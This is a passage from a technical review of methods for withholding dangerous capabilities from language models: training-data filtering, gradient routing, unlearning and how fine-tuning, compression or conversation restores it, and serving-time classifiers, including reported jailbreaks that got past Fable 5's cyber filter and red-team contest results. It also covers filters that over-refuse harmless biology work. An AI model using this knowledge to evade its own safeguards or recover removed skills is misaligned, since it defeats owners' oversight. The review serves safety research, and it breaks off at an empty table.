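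Filtering also seems to work better for keeping out knowledge than for preventing unwanted behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with harmful requests, from almost any text, whereas precise scientific facts come from a few documents. This conjecture fits the results so far.

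A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject even when that subject was filtered out of its training data. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions, and the one trained with their strictest token filter refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model while still answering ordinary requests. But the model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

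### Several models from one training run

Each filtered dataset produces one model, so an owner who wants to give virologists one set of abilities, security engineers another and the public neither would have to train three times. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as still one model with different safeguards, so they need no extra training runs. However, the company also built limits on AI research work into Fable 5.2 during training.

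Gradient routing is another way to get several versions of a model from one training run. During training, an algorithm computes a gradient, which shows how to adjust each weight to reduce the model's error. *Gradient Routing* (2024) proposed masking parts of the gradient so that chosen data change only chosen parts of the network. The owner can delete those parts afterwards. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed this into gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM.

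Most language models consist of many similar layers, and each layer contains a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which holds a large share of the weights. GRAM keeps a full-sized MLP in each layer as the core and adds a small auxiliary MLP for each restricted domain. The layer adds up their outputs:

output = E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + m₃E₃(x) + …

Here x is the input to the block, E₁ is the core, which is always on, and the other E's are the auxiliary modules. Each m is a switch set to 1 or 0.

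Training examples arrive in batches, and the label on a batch determines which parts of the network take part and which parts change.

| Batch | Parts that are on | Parts that training updates |
|---|---|---|
| General text | Core, and sometimes one module chosen at random | Everything that is on |
| Virology | Core and the virology module | The virology module always, the core with a set probability |
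| Unlabelled text | Core and every module | Everything |

In the table, "core" includes all the weights that the domains share, such as those that let the model relate one word to another. To withhold virology from a user, the owner sets the virology switch to 0 in every layer, so that what the module learned has no effect on the output.

The core learned some virology in the main experiment because training updated it on half of the virology batches. Roland and colleagues chose this compromise after testing different update probabilities on a collection of children's stories. When training never updated the core on batches about restricted topics, removal was strongest, but the model did worse on general text and on restricted topics with their modules on. When training always updated the core, the model did better on both, but it also did better on restricted topics with their modules off.

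The first row includes a random module because a module that has never processed general text interferes with the model's handling of that text when someone turns the module on. Using a random module in every general batch is also a mistake, because the core comes to depend on a module being on.

The switches protect a model only while the owner controls them, because someone who steals the whole file also gets the restricted modules and can turn them on. An owner that plans to publish the weights can delete those modules first.

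### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure removal by loss, the average error in predicting the next token. Raw losses are hard to compare, because progress slows as training goes on and some subjects are harder to predict than others. They therefore convert each loss into training time. They train a baseline model of the same size on all the data and record its loss on each domain along the way. For an altered model M and a domain D, the compute ratio is

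CR(M, D) = s(loss of M on D) / s(final loss of the baseline on D)

where s(ℓ) is the number of training steps the baseline took to reach loss ℓ.

Suppose the baseline trains for 100,000 steps, and the altered model, with its virology module off, has the same loss on virology papers as the baseline had at step 20,000. The ratio is then 20,000 / 100,000 = 0.2. The owner wants a ratio near 1 on general text and on every domain it keeps, and as low a ratio as possible on the domains it removes.

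Roland and colleagues find s by fitting the curve L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α) to the baseline's recorded losses and solving for s. The curve has no lower limit above zero, so a model that beats the baseline gets a ratio above 1.

If α were 0.1 and s₀ were zero, a model with a ratio of 0.2 would have a loss only 17% higher than the baseline's (5^0.1 ≈ 1.17), so the ratio is not the fraction of the baseline's ability that the model has. Even a perfectly filtered model won't have a ratio of zero, because general text teaches grammar and vocabulary that help with any subject. Rathi and Radford's factor of 7,000 is the same kind of measure, but they compared models of different sizes, while Roland and colleagues compared stages in the training of one model, so the two papers' figures aren't interchangeable.

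### The test on four restricted domains

The main test used models with 800 million parameters. The training data included 16 billion tokens of general web text, scientific papers and code. The four restricted domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, which stood in for a company's private software. Each contributed about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total.

GRAM nearly matched filtering, both on general text and on the kept and removed domains. With the virology module on, for instance, the model had a compute ratio of about 0.98 on virology. Turning on the other modules as well did not reduce that ratio. With four modules to switch on or off, an owner could serve 16 different sets of abilities from one model.

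The reported fivefold saving in computing depends on how many versions of the model the owner wants. The figure comes from comparing one GRAM run with training five filtered models, one on general data only and four that each add a single domain. The GRAM run uses as much computing as one ordinary run because Roland and colleagues shortened training slightly to make up for the extra weights. The four modules together add about 200 million weights to the model's 800 million, but a user who needs one domain runs only one module. An owner who plans to release a single restricted model can filter the data once, and GRAM would save nothing.

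Roland and colleagues also trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the data with model size. In these runs they kept virology and removed the other three domains. Larger models fell further behind the baseline on the removed domains but not on virology, and GRAM's results were close to those of filtering. The researchers tentatively suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which filtering doesn't remove, while larger models have more specialised knowledge to lose. The results at 2 and 5 billion parameters are the least certain because there was only one run at each size. GRAM's virology score at 5 billion also didn't fit the trend. The researchers attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients at that size, and their graph includes a guess at the correct value.

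### Trying to restore the removed domains

To test whether the removed abilities were really missing, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 512 sequences from each removed domain, about half a million tokens. They allowed up to 200 passes over the data and recorded the model's best result. GRAM resisted this fine-tuning much better than a model that had learned everything and then gone through unlearning. In that model, fine-tuning reversed most of the unlearning.

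This attack is weak, using nearly 600 times fewer tokens than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, and it gets weaker as the models grow. Half a million tokens is about 22% of what the smallest baseline was trained on in each restricted domain, but only 0.2% for the largest. Larger models resisted recovery better in these runs, partly because the attack was fixed, as Roland and colleagues acknowledge. Rathi and Radford instead measured how much fine-tuning filtered models needed to match an unfiltered one, and larger models needed less as a share of their original training. A filtered frontier model may therefore not be harder to retrain than a small one, relative to the training each originally took.

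### When the labels are wrong

In the GRAM experiments described so far, every restricted document was correctly labelled. Roland and colleagues also tested incomplete labelling by hiding half the labels while training 400-million-parameter models. Filtering treats unlabelled text as general text, so the filtered model learned from about half of the restricted material. Its compute ratio on the removed domains was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM, which had a small loss on general text (0.96 against 0.99).

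The likely reason is an effect called absorption. Once labelled papers have made one module good at virology, an unlabelled virology paper tends to change that module more than the core. Deleting the module then also removes what it learned from unlabelled papers. Shilov and colleagues measured this with an earlier form of gradient routing, in a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They wanted to remove the Spanish, and left a fifth of it unlabelled. The rest of the network learned about as much Spanish from those 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, which is less than 1% as many.

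Spanish is much easier to tell from English than virology is from general biology, so the leak would probably be larger in practice. GRAM also needed a slightly smaller core and much smaller modules to handle the unlabelled data, and an owner wouldn't know in advance how many labels were missing. Rathi and Radford are more optimistic about filtering with poor labels. They report that even a weak classifier can work if the owner sets it to remove text on slight suspicion and then trains with enough computing power to make up for the good text lost.

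### Filtering, GRAM or separate branches

An owner can also train one model on general data and then fine-tune a branch for each restricted domain. A full branch is a complete copy of the model. A cheaper kind freezes the shared model and trains a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a compact set of extra weights that the owner can attach or leave off. Roland and colleagues give the most detailed figures for the children's stories, where the restricted domains were topics such as alien encounters. All the numbers are compute ratios:

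| Method | General text | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Full branches | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Adapters removed the topics more thoroughly than GRAM but reduced performance on general text more. In the 800-million-parameter test, the two did about equally well, but GRAM's modules worked together, whereas attaching more than one adapter generally made the model worse. With half the labels hidden, adapters did as badly as filtering because the shared model had already learned from the unlabelled text.

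Filtering is the obvious choice for a single restricted model. If the owner needs several versions and has reliable labels, adapters seem a better starting point, because they don't change the main training run and the owner can add a domain later. However, they may lack the capacity for much larger amounts of restricted data. GRAM makes most sense when labels are patchy or users need several domains at once. Roland and colleagues admit that putting it into production would take considerable work, and they haven't tested how it interacts with the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

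### Overlapping knowledge and the limits of loss

None of these methods determines where one capability ends and another begins. When Shilov and colleagues filtered only the biology articles out of Wikipedia, the model still learned some biology from articles on medicine and chemistry. When they removed those articles too, the model lost more biology but also got worse at medicine and chemistry. Their version of gradient routing improved this trade-off but didn't eliminate it, and required about 5% more computation.

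This problem is severe for the coding agent that should repair security holes but not write exploits. The cybersecurity data in the GRAM test were research papers on security, networking and operating systems, and ordinary code stayed in the core. Turning off the cybersecurity module makes the model worse at predicting such papers. It may have much less effect on the model's ability to find and exploit a memory error, but nobody tested that.

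Measuring loss can't settle that question, and it is the only measure in both the GRAM paper and the work by Shilov and colleagues, whose models were too small for useful tests of dangerous skills. Where researchers have tested real tasks, the results are encouraging. Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and their token-filtered models answered common health questions from the public correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". But medical exams mostly test facts, which filtering should remove best. Roland and colleagues examined sample sentences and found the added loss mainly on specialist words such as "fission" and "scission". A model that can't predict a field's vocabulary has probably lost facts about the field, but writing an exploit depends much more on reasoning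 about how a program behaves.

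## Removing a capability after training

Filtering and GRAM require the owner to decide what to leave out before training begins. Often nobody knows that a model has a dangerous skill until somebody tests the finished model, and retraining it from scratch would cost too much. Unlearning is a cheaper way to remove the skill from the trained model. One family of methods works on the model's outputs, another works on its internal activity, and a third copies the altered model into a fresh network.

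### Raising the loss on target data

Gradient ascent, the simplest version of the general recipe, raises the loss on target texts by making them improbable. It minimises

L = E[log π(x)]

where π(x) is the probability that the model gives to target text x. A logarithm has no lower limit, so training can keep pushing until the model produces nonsense. Owners usually add the recipe's Retain term.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Shi and Wang used on their household agent, makes the push fade:

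L = −(2/β) · E[log σ(−β · log(π(x)/π₀(x)))]

Here π₀ is the original model, σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how quickly the training signal fades. If r is π(x)/π₀(x), the training signal from each text is the gradient-ascent signal multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). This multiplier starts at 1 and, with β = 0.1, falls to about 0.18 once the text has become ten billion times less likely. A passage of 100 tokens reaches that point when each token becomes about 20% less likely.

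### Scrambling the internal representation

Each layer of a language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its representation, and passes it to the next layer. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) corrupts these lists when the text concerns the target:

L = E[‖h(t) − s·u‖²] on target text + b · E[‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²] on retained text

Here h(t) is the representation of token t at a chosen layer, and h₀(t) is the original model's representation of t at that layer. The vector u is a fixed random direction, s scales it, and b is the weight of the second term. The first term moves the representation of every hazardous token towards the same meaningless vector, which leaves the later layers little usable information. The second term keeps the representations of harmless text close to those of the original model.

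### Distilling into a fresh network

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first apply an ordinary unlearning method and then use the result as the teacher. The student minimises

L = E[KL(teacher's predictions ‖ student's predictions)]

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they agree. A student that starts from random weights learns only what the teacher displays, so a skill that the teacher has but never shows should stay behind.

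Lee and colleagues base their case for a fresh student on an experiment with two small models of 100 million parameters, one trained on equal amounts of English and Korean and the other only on English. They trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both Korean and English text until the two almost agreed. When they then trained both models on a little Korean, the bilingual one picked up the language much faster. A randomly initialised student that had copied the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. So even a model that behaves just like one that never saw the data may still hold the skill in its weights.

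Training a fresh student costs almost as much as starting again. A cheaper version, called UNDO, damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

w_start = (1 − α) · w_unlearned + α · β · N

N is random noise, β is its scale, and α sets how much of the old network to destroy. More damage made the skill harder to recover, but repairing the network then took more compute. At the strongest setting, the skill was as hard to relearn as it was for a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The method used 60–80% as much compute as training that model, and the owner had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

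### WMDP and its successors

Most tests of these methods use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark released in 2024 with RMU. It contains 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry (*ICCU*, 2026). Researchers usually pair it with MMLU, a general exam of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. A method counts as successful if WMDP accuracy falls to about 25%, the score expected from guessing, while the MMLU score holds steady.

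*Where, What, and How to Forget* (November 2026) still uses WMDP as the target for removal. But WMDP tests only factual knowledge, and only with direct questions. MMLU contains few questions close to the target, so a model can lose most of its harmless microbiology knowledge without the loss showing in its MMLU score.

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) addresses both faults with WMDP++. It adds attempts to extract the hazardous answers, including jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's limits), and safe questions that are close to the dangerous ones, 100 on biology and 100 on cybersecurity. These are the biology results for Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. SimNPO is a version of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model.

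| | Hazardous questions, asked directly | Hazardous questions, best extraction | MMLU | Nearby safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.1% | – | 60.1% | 100% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 40.2% | 26% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 49.0% | 36% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 37.1% | 29% |

RMU and SimNPO appear equally effective when the model is asked direct questions. Under pressure, most of the removed capability returns with SimNPO and almost none with RMU. However, RMU also lowers the model's accuracy on safe biology questions from 100% to 26%, which is no better than guessing. Another language model wrote the safe questions, and a human expert checked only the cybersecurity set. But the original model gave the expected answer to every biology question, and the drop in accuracy is too large for a few bad questions to explain.

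### Why the knowledge survives

Training rewards a model for not producing the target, and blocking the knowledge achieves that as well as destroying it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for the difference inside the network. They gave each neuron a score for each fact:

score = activation × (change in the answer's probability per unit of activation)

A neuron's score is positive if it promotes the answer and negative if it suppresses it. Erasing a fact should shrink the positive scores. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model trained to forget facts about celebrities, the negative scores grew more than the positive ones shrank. The new suppressing neurons were mainly in the parts of the network that link one token to another.

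After one common removal method, a readout of the model's middle layers favoured the right answer over a wrong one only about 20% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A result so far below chance suggests hidden knowledge, as it would in an exam.

These scores are estimates, and a neuron with a negative score may not be what suppresses the knowledge. Better evidence comes from preventing the suppressors from forming. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, did this by nearly freezing every weight that did not already promote the target. When they applied the method to harmful requests in Qwen2.5-3B, the model refused 91.0% of them, and 88.6% after further training. Without the freeze, the refusal rate fell from 90.5% to 81.2%. The freeze barely changed the initial refusal rate but made refusals more durable under further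 training, as the suppressor account predicts.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer another explanation. A model's representations vary a great deal along a few directions, which many texts share, and only slightly along the rest. Unlearning mostly changes the busy directions, and later training quickly changes them back. Under a simplified, linear model of training, the share of the change that relearning undoes along one direction is

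recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

where σ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, then by the time relearning has undone 90% of the change along the first, it has undone only about 2% along the second. The two explanations are compatible, since suppressors that act along widely shared directions would presumably be the easiest to disturb.

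### How much comes back

Several teams have measured the return of removed knowledge. Xiao and colleagues trained unlearned models on four fifths of the subject matter of the target questions and tested them on the remaining fifth, so a correct answer had to come from knowledge already in the weights. Yang and colleagues trained on either a tenth of the target set or 1,000 harmless instructions. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) left the weights unchanged and only asked the model to reconsider its answer.

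| Target and model | What followed | Method | Original | Unlearned | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity, Llama-3.1-8B | Related training | RMU | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| WMDP biology, Llama-3.1-8B | Related training | RMU | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| Celebrity facts, Llama-3.2-3B | Related training | Gradient ascent | 91.9% | 0% | 68.4% |
| Celebrity facts, Llama-3.2-3B | Harmless training | Gradient ascent | 91.9% | 0% | 16.7% |
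| WMDP biology, Llama-3-8B | "Reconsider" | NPO | 66.9% | 24.9% | 47.8% |
| WMDP biology, Llama-3-8B | "Reconsider" | RMU | 66.9% | 26.9% | 26.8% |

Removed capabilities can return very quickly. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ten steps of fine-tuning reversed NPO on the Harry Potter books. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested the removal of a skill instead of facts. They removed Qwen3-8B's ability to write Perl programs and measured that ability by whether the programs ran. In all five of their cleanest removals, eight examples restored at least half of the lost performance.

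The evidence that harmless fine-tuning restores removed knowledge is more mixed than its reputation suggests. The table contains zeros because Yang and colleagues kept only questions that the unlearned model had answered wrongly. Each question had three options, so random guessing would get about a third right. On Llama, no method scored above a third after harmless training, so those scores are weak evidence that knowledge returned. Gradient ascent on Qwen-2.5 provides clearer evidence, with a score of 63.6%. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* cites a more worrying experiment by Łucki and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous knowledge that RMU had removed.

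Compression can undo unlearning without any training. Companies often round a model's weights to fewer bits so it can run on cheaper hardware. A weight that unlearning barely changed may then round back to its old value. In a common 16-bit format, values near 0.0123 are about 0.00006 apart, so a change of less than 0.00003 disappears. Proud and Fram found that in some of their Perl runs, the effect of unlearning on the model's predictions was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved 16-bit copy than in the copy they had trained.

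Rounding to 4 bits is much coarser. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Barros, 2026) reports that ordinary unlearning of Llama-2-7B often makes changes too small to survive it, and that concentrating the changes in a small adapter helps. With a newer method, in *KUDA* (2026), removal survived both 8-bit and 4-bit rounding, though the model lost some general ability. Results at 4 bits were mixed in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026). Two measures of remembered news articles rose by 4.7 and 9.4 points, while both measures for books fell. Compression therefore seems to undo mainly small edits, and an owner can check for this by testing the compressed model.

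Whether conversation can recover removed knowledge depends on both the method and the model. NPO lost about half of its effect on Llama when Pan and Wang asked the model to reconsider its answers, but accuracy hardly changed on another model, Zephyr-7B. RMU kept its effect on both. They suspect that RMU makes the model rigid, because Llama with RMU changed its answer in only 17.6% of cases even when told it was wrong, compared with 98.6% with NPO. But when they barred the model from repeating its first answer, it picked the right one 36.8% of the time, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. Knowledge that RMU has scrambled seems impossible to recover through conversation, although fine-tuning can recover it.

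### The strongest attempts in 2026

Combining several methods gives the best results. Xiao and colleagues started with MLP Breaking, a relative of RMU that pushes the output of each MLP block away from what it was on target text. They added an existing technique, CIR, which keeps updates away from directions shared with general text. Their own method, minor component unlearning (MCU), confines the loss to the minor directions that relearning restores slowly. On WMDP cybersecurity, accuracy after training on related data was 55.8% for MLP Breaking alone, 37.2% with CIR and 31.6% with both additions, while MMLU stayed within half a point of the original. Most of the reduction came from CIR, and adding MCU to plain RMU made almost no difference (54.6% against 53.9%).

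Li and colleagues report even smaller losses for their method of blocking suppressors. After they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on a fifth of the target data, its WMDP accuracy went from 31.9% to 32.5% on biology and from 27.3% to 27.4% on cybersecurity. CIR did about as well in the same test, and its cybersecurity score fell slightly. But in the test by Xiao and colleagues, which used four fifths of the data, accuracy with CIR rose by 17 points. The most likely reason for the difference is that Li and colleagues used a much weaker attack, though the models and settings also differed. The word "robust" in a paper's title therefore means little unless the reader knows which attack was tested. Xiao and colleagues say they did not test MCU against jailbreaks or compression.

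*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds the same gap across the field. Developers often report that their defences withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other teams attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred steps.

Distillation also looks weaker on a realistic target. Lee and colleagues tested UNDO on Gemma-2-2B with WMDP, against seven kinds of retraining. It slowed relearning in every case, but MMLU fell by nearly 5%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. They blame the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much data as the model's original training. A company with its own training data could run a longer one, so this approach probably has the most room to improve.

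### Exclusive unlearning

All these methods need examples of what to remove, and nobody can list every harmful request. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, turn the problem round by listing what to keep and forgetting the rest. Their objective is

L = λ · E[log π(x)] on text the model writes itself + (1 − λ) · E[−log π(x)] on retained data

The first term again uses gradient ascent, but on text the model tends to write, as a proxy for everything it knows. This pushes the model towards predicting every token with equal probability. The second term is ordinary training on, for example, medical instructions. When a prompt leads to nearly uniform predictions, the software around the model returns a fixed refusal, so part of the protection is outside the weights.

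Exclusive unlearning works well for a narrow product. Llama-3.2-3B originally gave harmful answers to 18.1% and 10.2% of the prompts in two jailbreak sets. Fine-tuning it on medical data alone raised both rates to about 60%, whereas exclusive unlearning cut them to 0.1% and 0.2%. Its average score on four medical exams rose slightly, from 42.9% to 44.7%. Keeping mathematics instead of medicine worked about as well.

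The method removes nearly all of the model's abilities outside the domain it keeps. OLMo-2-7B went from solving 71% of a set of school mathematics problems to solving 0.4% when only medicine was kept. The forgetting is also shallow. Training on 400 harmless examples raised the success rate of attacks to about 40%, and Sasaki and colleagues recommend the method only for models that nobody will fine-tune afterwards. They also found that the model could still answer some general questions about health and biology because these resemble medicine. Dangerous knowledge of virology might survive for the same reason, and their general collections of harmful questions are not enough to tell whether it does.

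### Signs of failure

An owner can spot many bad removals without mounting a serious attack. The signs include:

- Nearby harmless knowledge collapses while the general score holds. After RMU, Zephyr-7B lost about one point on MMLU, but its accuracy on the safe biology questions in WMDP++ fell from 98% to 47%. Skills suffer too. When Proud and Fram removed Perl by editing every layer, three of five runs damaged Bash, another programming language, before reaching the target. Adding Bash to the retained data didn't help: in five new runs, Bash failed first every time.
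- The model can't give an answer but can still recognise it. Two models that refused all 159 questions about places picked the true answer 90.8% of the time when it was among the options, against 96.2% for the intact model.
- Performance falls off a cliff. In one run, the share of Perl problems solved dropped from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps. Replies that are empty or break off are another warning.
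- The model stops responding to correction, as Llama did after RMU.
- The copy that users will get scores differently from the copy that the owner tested.

### When unlearning is good enough

Unlearning is a reasonable defence when the weights stay on the owner's servers and the likely adversary can only send prompts. RMU kept Llama-3-8B's score on hazardous biology questions within a few points of guessing under every jailbreak that Diamant and colleagues tried. Unlearning can also remove neighbouring knowledge, so the owner has to decide whether the product can do without it. Losing microbiology would matter little for a customer-service assistant but might make a research assistant useless.

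Selling fine-tuning as a service makes removal harder, because customers can restore the capability, perhaps by accident. But the owner still controls the model between a customer's training run and its use. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) describes K-FADE, a method whose changes the owner can reapply after each run. Full fine-tuning undoes K-FADE's removal, as it does with the other methods, but reapplying the changes removed the capability again in the paper's WMDP tests.

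Once the owner publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model, and the owner can't reapply the edit to other people's copies. Suppression may still be enough to keep ordinary users from finding a private fact by accident, but it is not enough for weapons knowledge or exploit writing. Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning can't be the whole safety case for an open-weight model. An owner who plans to release the weights of a model should filter its training data from the start. If the model already exists and the owner plans to distil it into a smaller one for release anyway, unlearning the skill before distilling takes little extra effort and protects much better than editing the finished model.

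## Withholding a capability while the model is being served

An owner who keeps a model's weights on its own servers can withhold a capability without changing the weights. Every request passes through software the owner controls, which can refuse the request, send it to a weaker model, reword it, or adjust the network's calculations while it answers. If the model is an agent, the owner can also take away its tools. These controls are quick to apply and undo, and they let one set of weights serve customers with different permissions. But the capability stays in the weights, so an attacker who gets past the controls may get all of it.

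### The classifiers around Fable 5

The most familiar of these controls is a classifier, a separate AI system that labels requests or answers as allowed or forbidden. Fable 5 has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI development, and another that detects rivals' attempts to distil Claude into their own models.

Anthropic's system card explains that the cyber classifier works in two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic by looking at the model's internal activity. Probes are usually very simple. A typical one takes the text's representation h at some layer and computes

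score = w · h + b

where training has set w and b so that forbidden text scores high. The model has to calculate h anyway, so this check costs almost nothing. When the probe flags a conversation, a second language model examines it, and the two verdicts together determine whether the system blocks it. Running the second model on every request would cost far more.

In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to the fallback model, and a notice names the model that answered. The API by default returns a refusal with a stated category, and developers must turn on fallback themselves. The same flag may therefore give a chat user a slightly worse answer but stop a developer's program partway through a job.

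The classifier can take a while to recognise an attack. Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench, a set of tasks that involve writing exploits for the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. The classifier flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. That delay makes sense because an exploit attempt starts out much like ordinary debugging. The user keeps whatever the model produced before the flag, but that output may not be very useful. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that a version of Fable 5 that blocked flagged requests outright made no progress on the company's cyber tests.

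The same announcement reports that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5. Fallbacks were much more common for some users than others. A novelist might never trigger a classifier, while a virologist would have triggered one in nearly every working session.

### Why most flags can be wrong

When targets are rare, even an accurate classifier flags mostly harmless requests. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose 0.03% of requests are targets, and a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, 300 are targets, and the classifier catches 270. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,700 harmless ones. Only 270 of roughly 1,270 flags are correct, or about 21%. In general,

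share of flags that are correct = p·c / (p·c + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of requests that are targets, c is the share of targets caught and f is the share of harmless requests wrongly flagged. The 0.03% is a realistic order of magnitude. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that its original filter on AI development would affect about that share of traffic.

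Catching more targets hardly improves the result, since only 23% of flags are correct even with c at 100%. Cutting the rate of wrong flags to 0.01% instead raises the figure to 73%, which is a good reason to have a second stage that checks the first. The second stage helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the probe.

Errors also add up over a session. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests and its errors are independent, a harmless session of 50 requests has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm. Fallback makes these mistakes less disruptive, since the user still gets an answer from a fairly capable model.

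### Loosening the biology filter

At launch, Fable 5 handed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including many that were plainly harmless. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough, because the new model could help with real laboratory research and a skilled attacker could present weapons work as medicine. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The company blocked nearly the whole subject so it could release the model for everything else, and planned to narrow the filter later.

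It did so on August 7, 2026. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed from forbidden content, with advice from outside experts. They then used those rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Most questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which rules out Fable 5 for professional drug development. Constantin (2026), in *'Access versus catastrophe'*, quotes one user joking that the updated model still refuses to explain how babies are made.

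The 85% figure doesn't show how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses. That number is important because an owner can always reduce fallbacks by making a classifier less sensitive. Anthropic reports checking that the new one still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no rate.

The weaker model also changed. By August, biology requests fell back to Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8. Flagged cyber requests still went to Opus 4.8, according to the benchmark notes to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the next version in September. Anthropic's policy was to use the most recent Opus, so keeping the older model for cyber requests suggests that it did not consider Opus 5 weak enough to be a safe fallback there, though the company doesn't give a reason.

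### When someone gets past the cyber filter

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on July 1.

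Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor. Every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The post explains that Fable 5's classifier has a deliberately wide safety margin, so it also blocks requests that are probably harmless. A narrow jailbreak may only get requests within that margin past the classifier, whereas a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The distinction is fair, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in making it.

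The episode also shows how quickly an owner can repair this kind of control. In less than three weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, without having to retrain Fable 5. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. In September, the company reported that Fable 5.1 would have about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in its coding tool. Part of that drop came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities, but still not to write exploits for them. The figure therefore overstates how much more accurate the classifier became.

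Outside testers found the original filter difficult but possible to break. The UK AI Security Institute got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities within a few hours. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't get it to complete long tasks reliably. A public contest tested similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. It drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two jailbreaks, each limited to one task. Contestants couldn't automate their attempts through the API or rewind a conversation after a block.

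Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could rewind, completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks on Fable 5 and 57% on Opus 4.8 with that model's usual safeguards. Some of these tasks were very simple, so the 5% isn't an estimate of how often serious attacks would succeed. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak gets most or all of Mythos 5's cyber skills.

### Lifting the filter for vetted users

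With vetted access, a provider deals with dual use by considering who is asking as well as what they ask for. Anthropic runs one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences, and each relaxes only the safeguards for its own field. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has more levels. It began in May 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that the company added two tiers, Blue and Red, in August. Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis and checking patches. Red is for authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems and for vulnerability research. OpenAI's help page sets out what each tier gets, and by late November the main entries were:

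| Model | No approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
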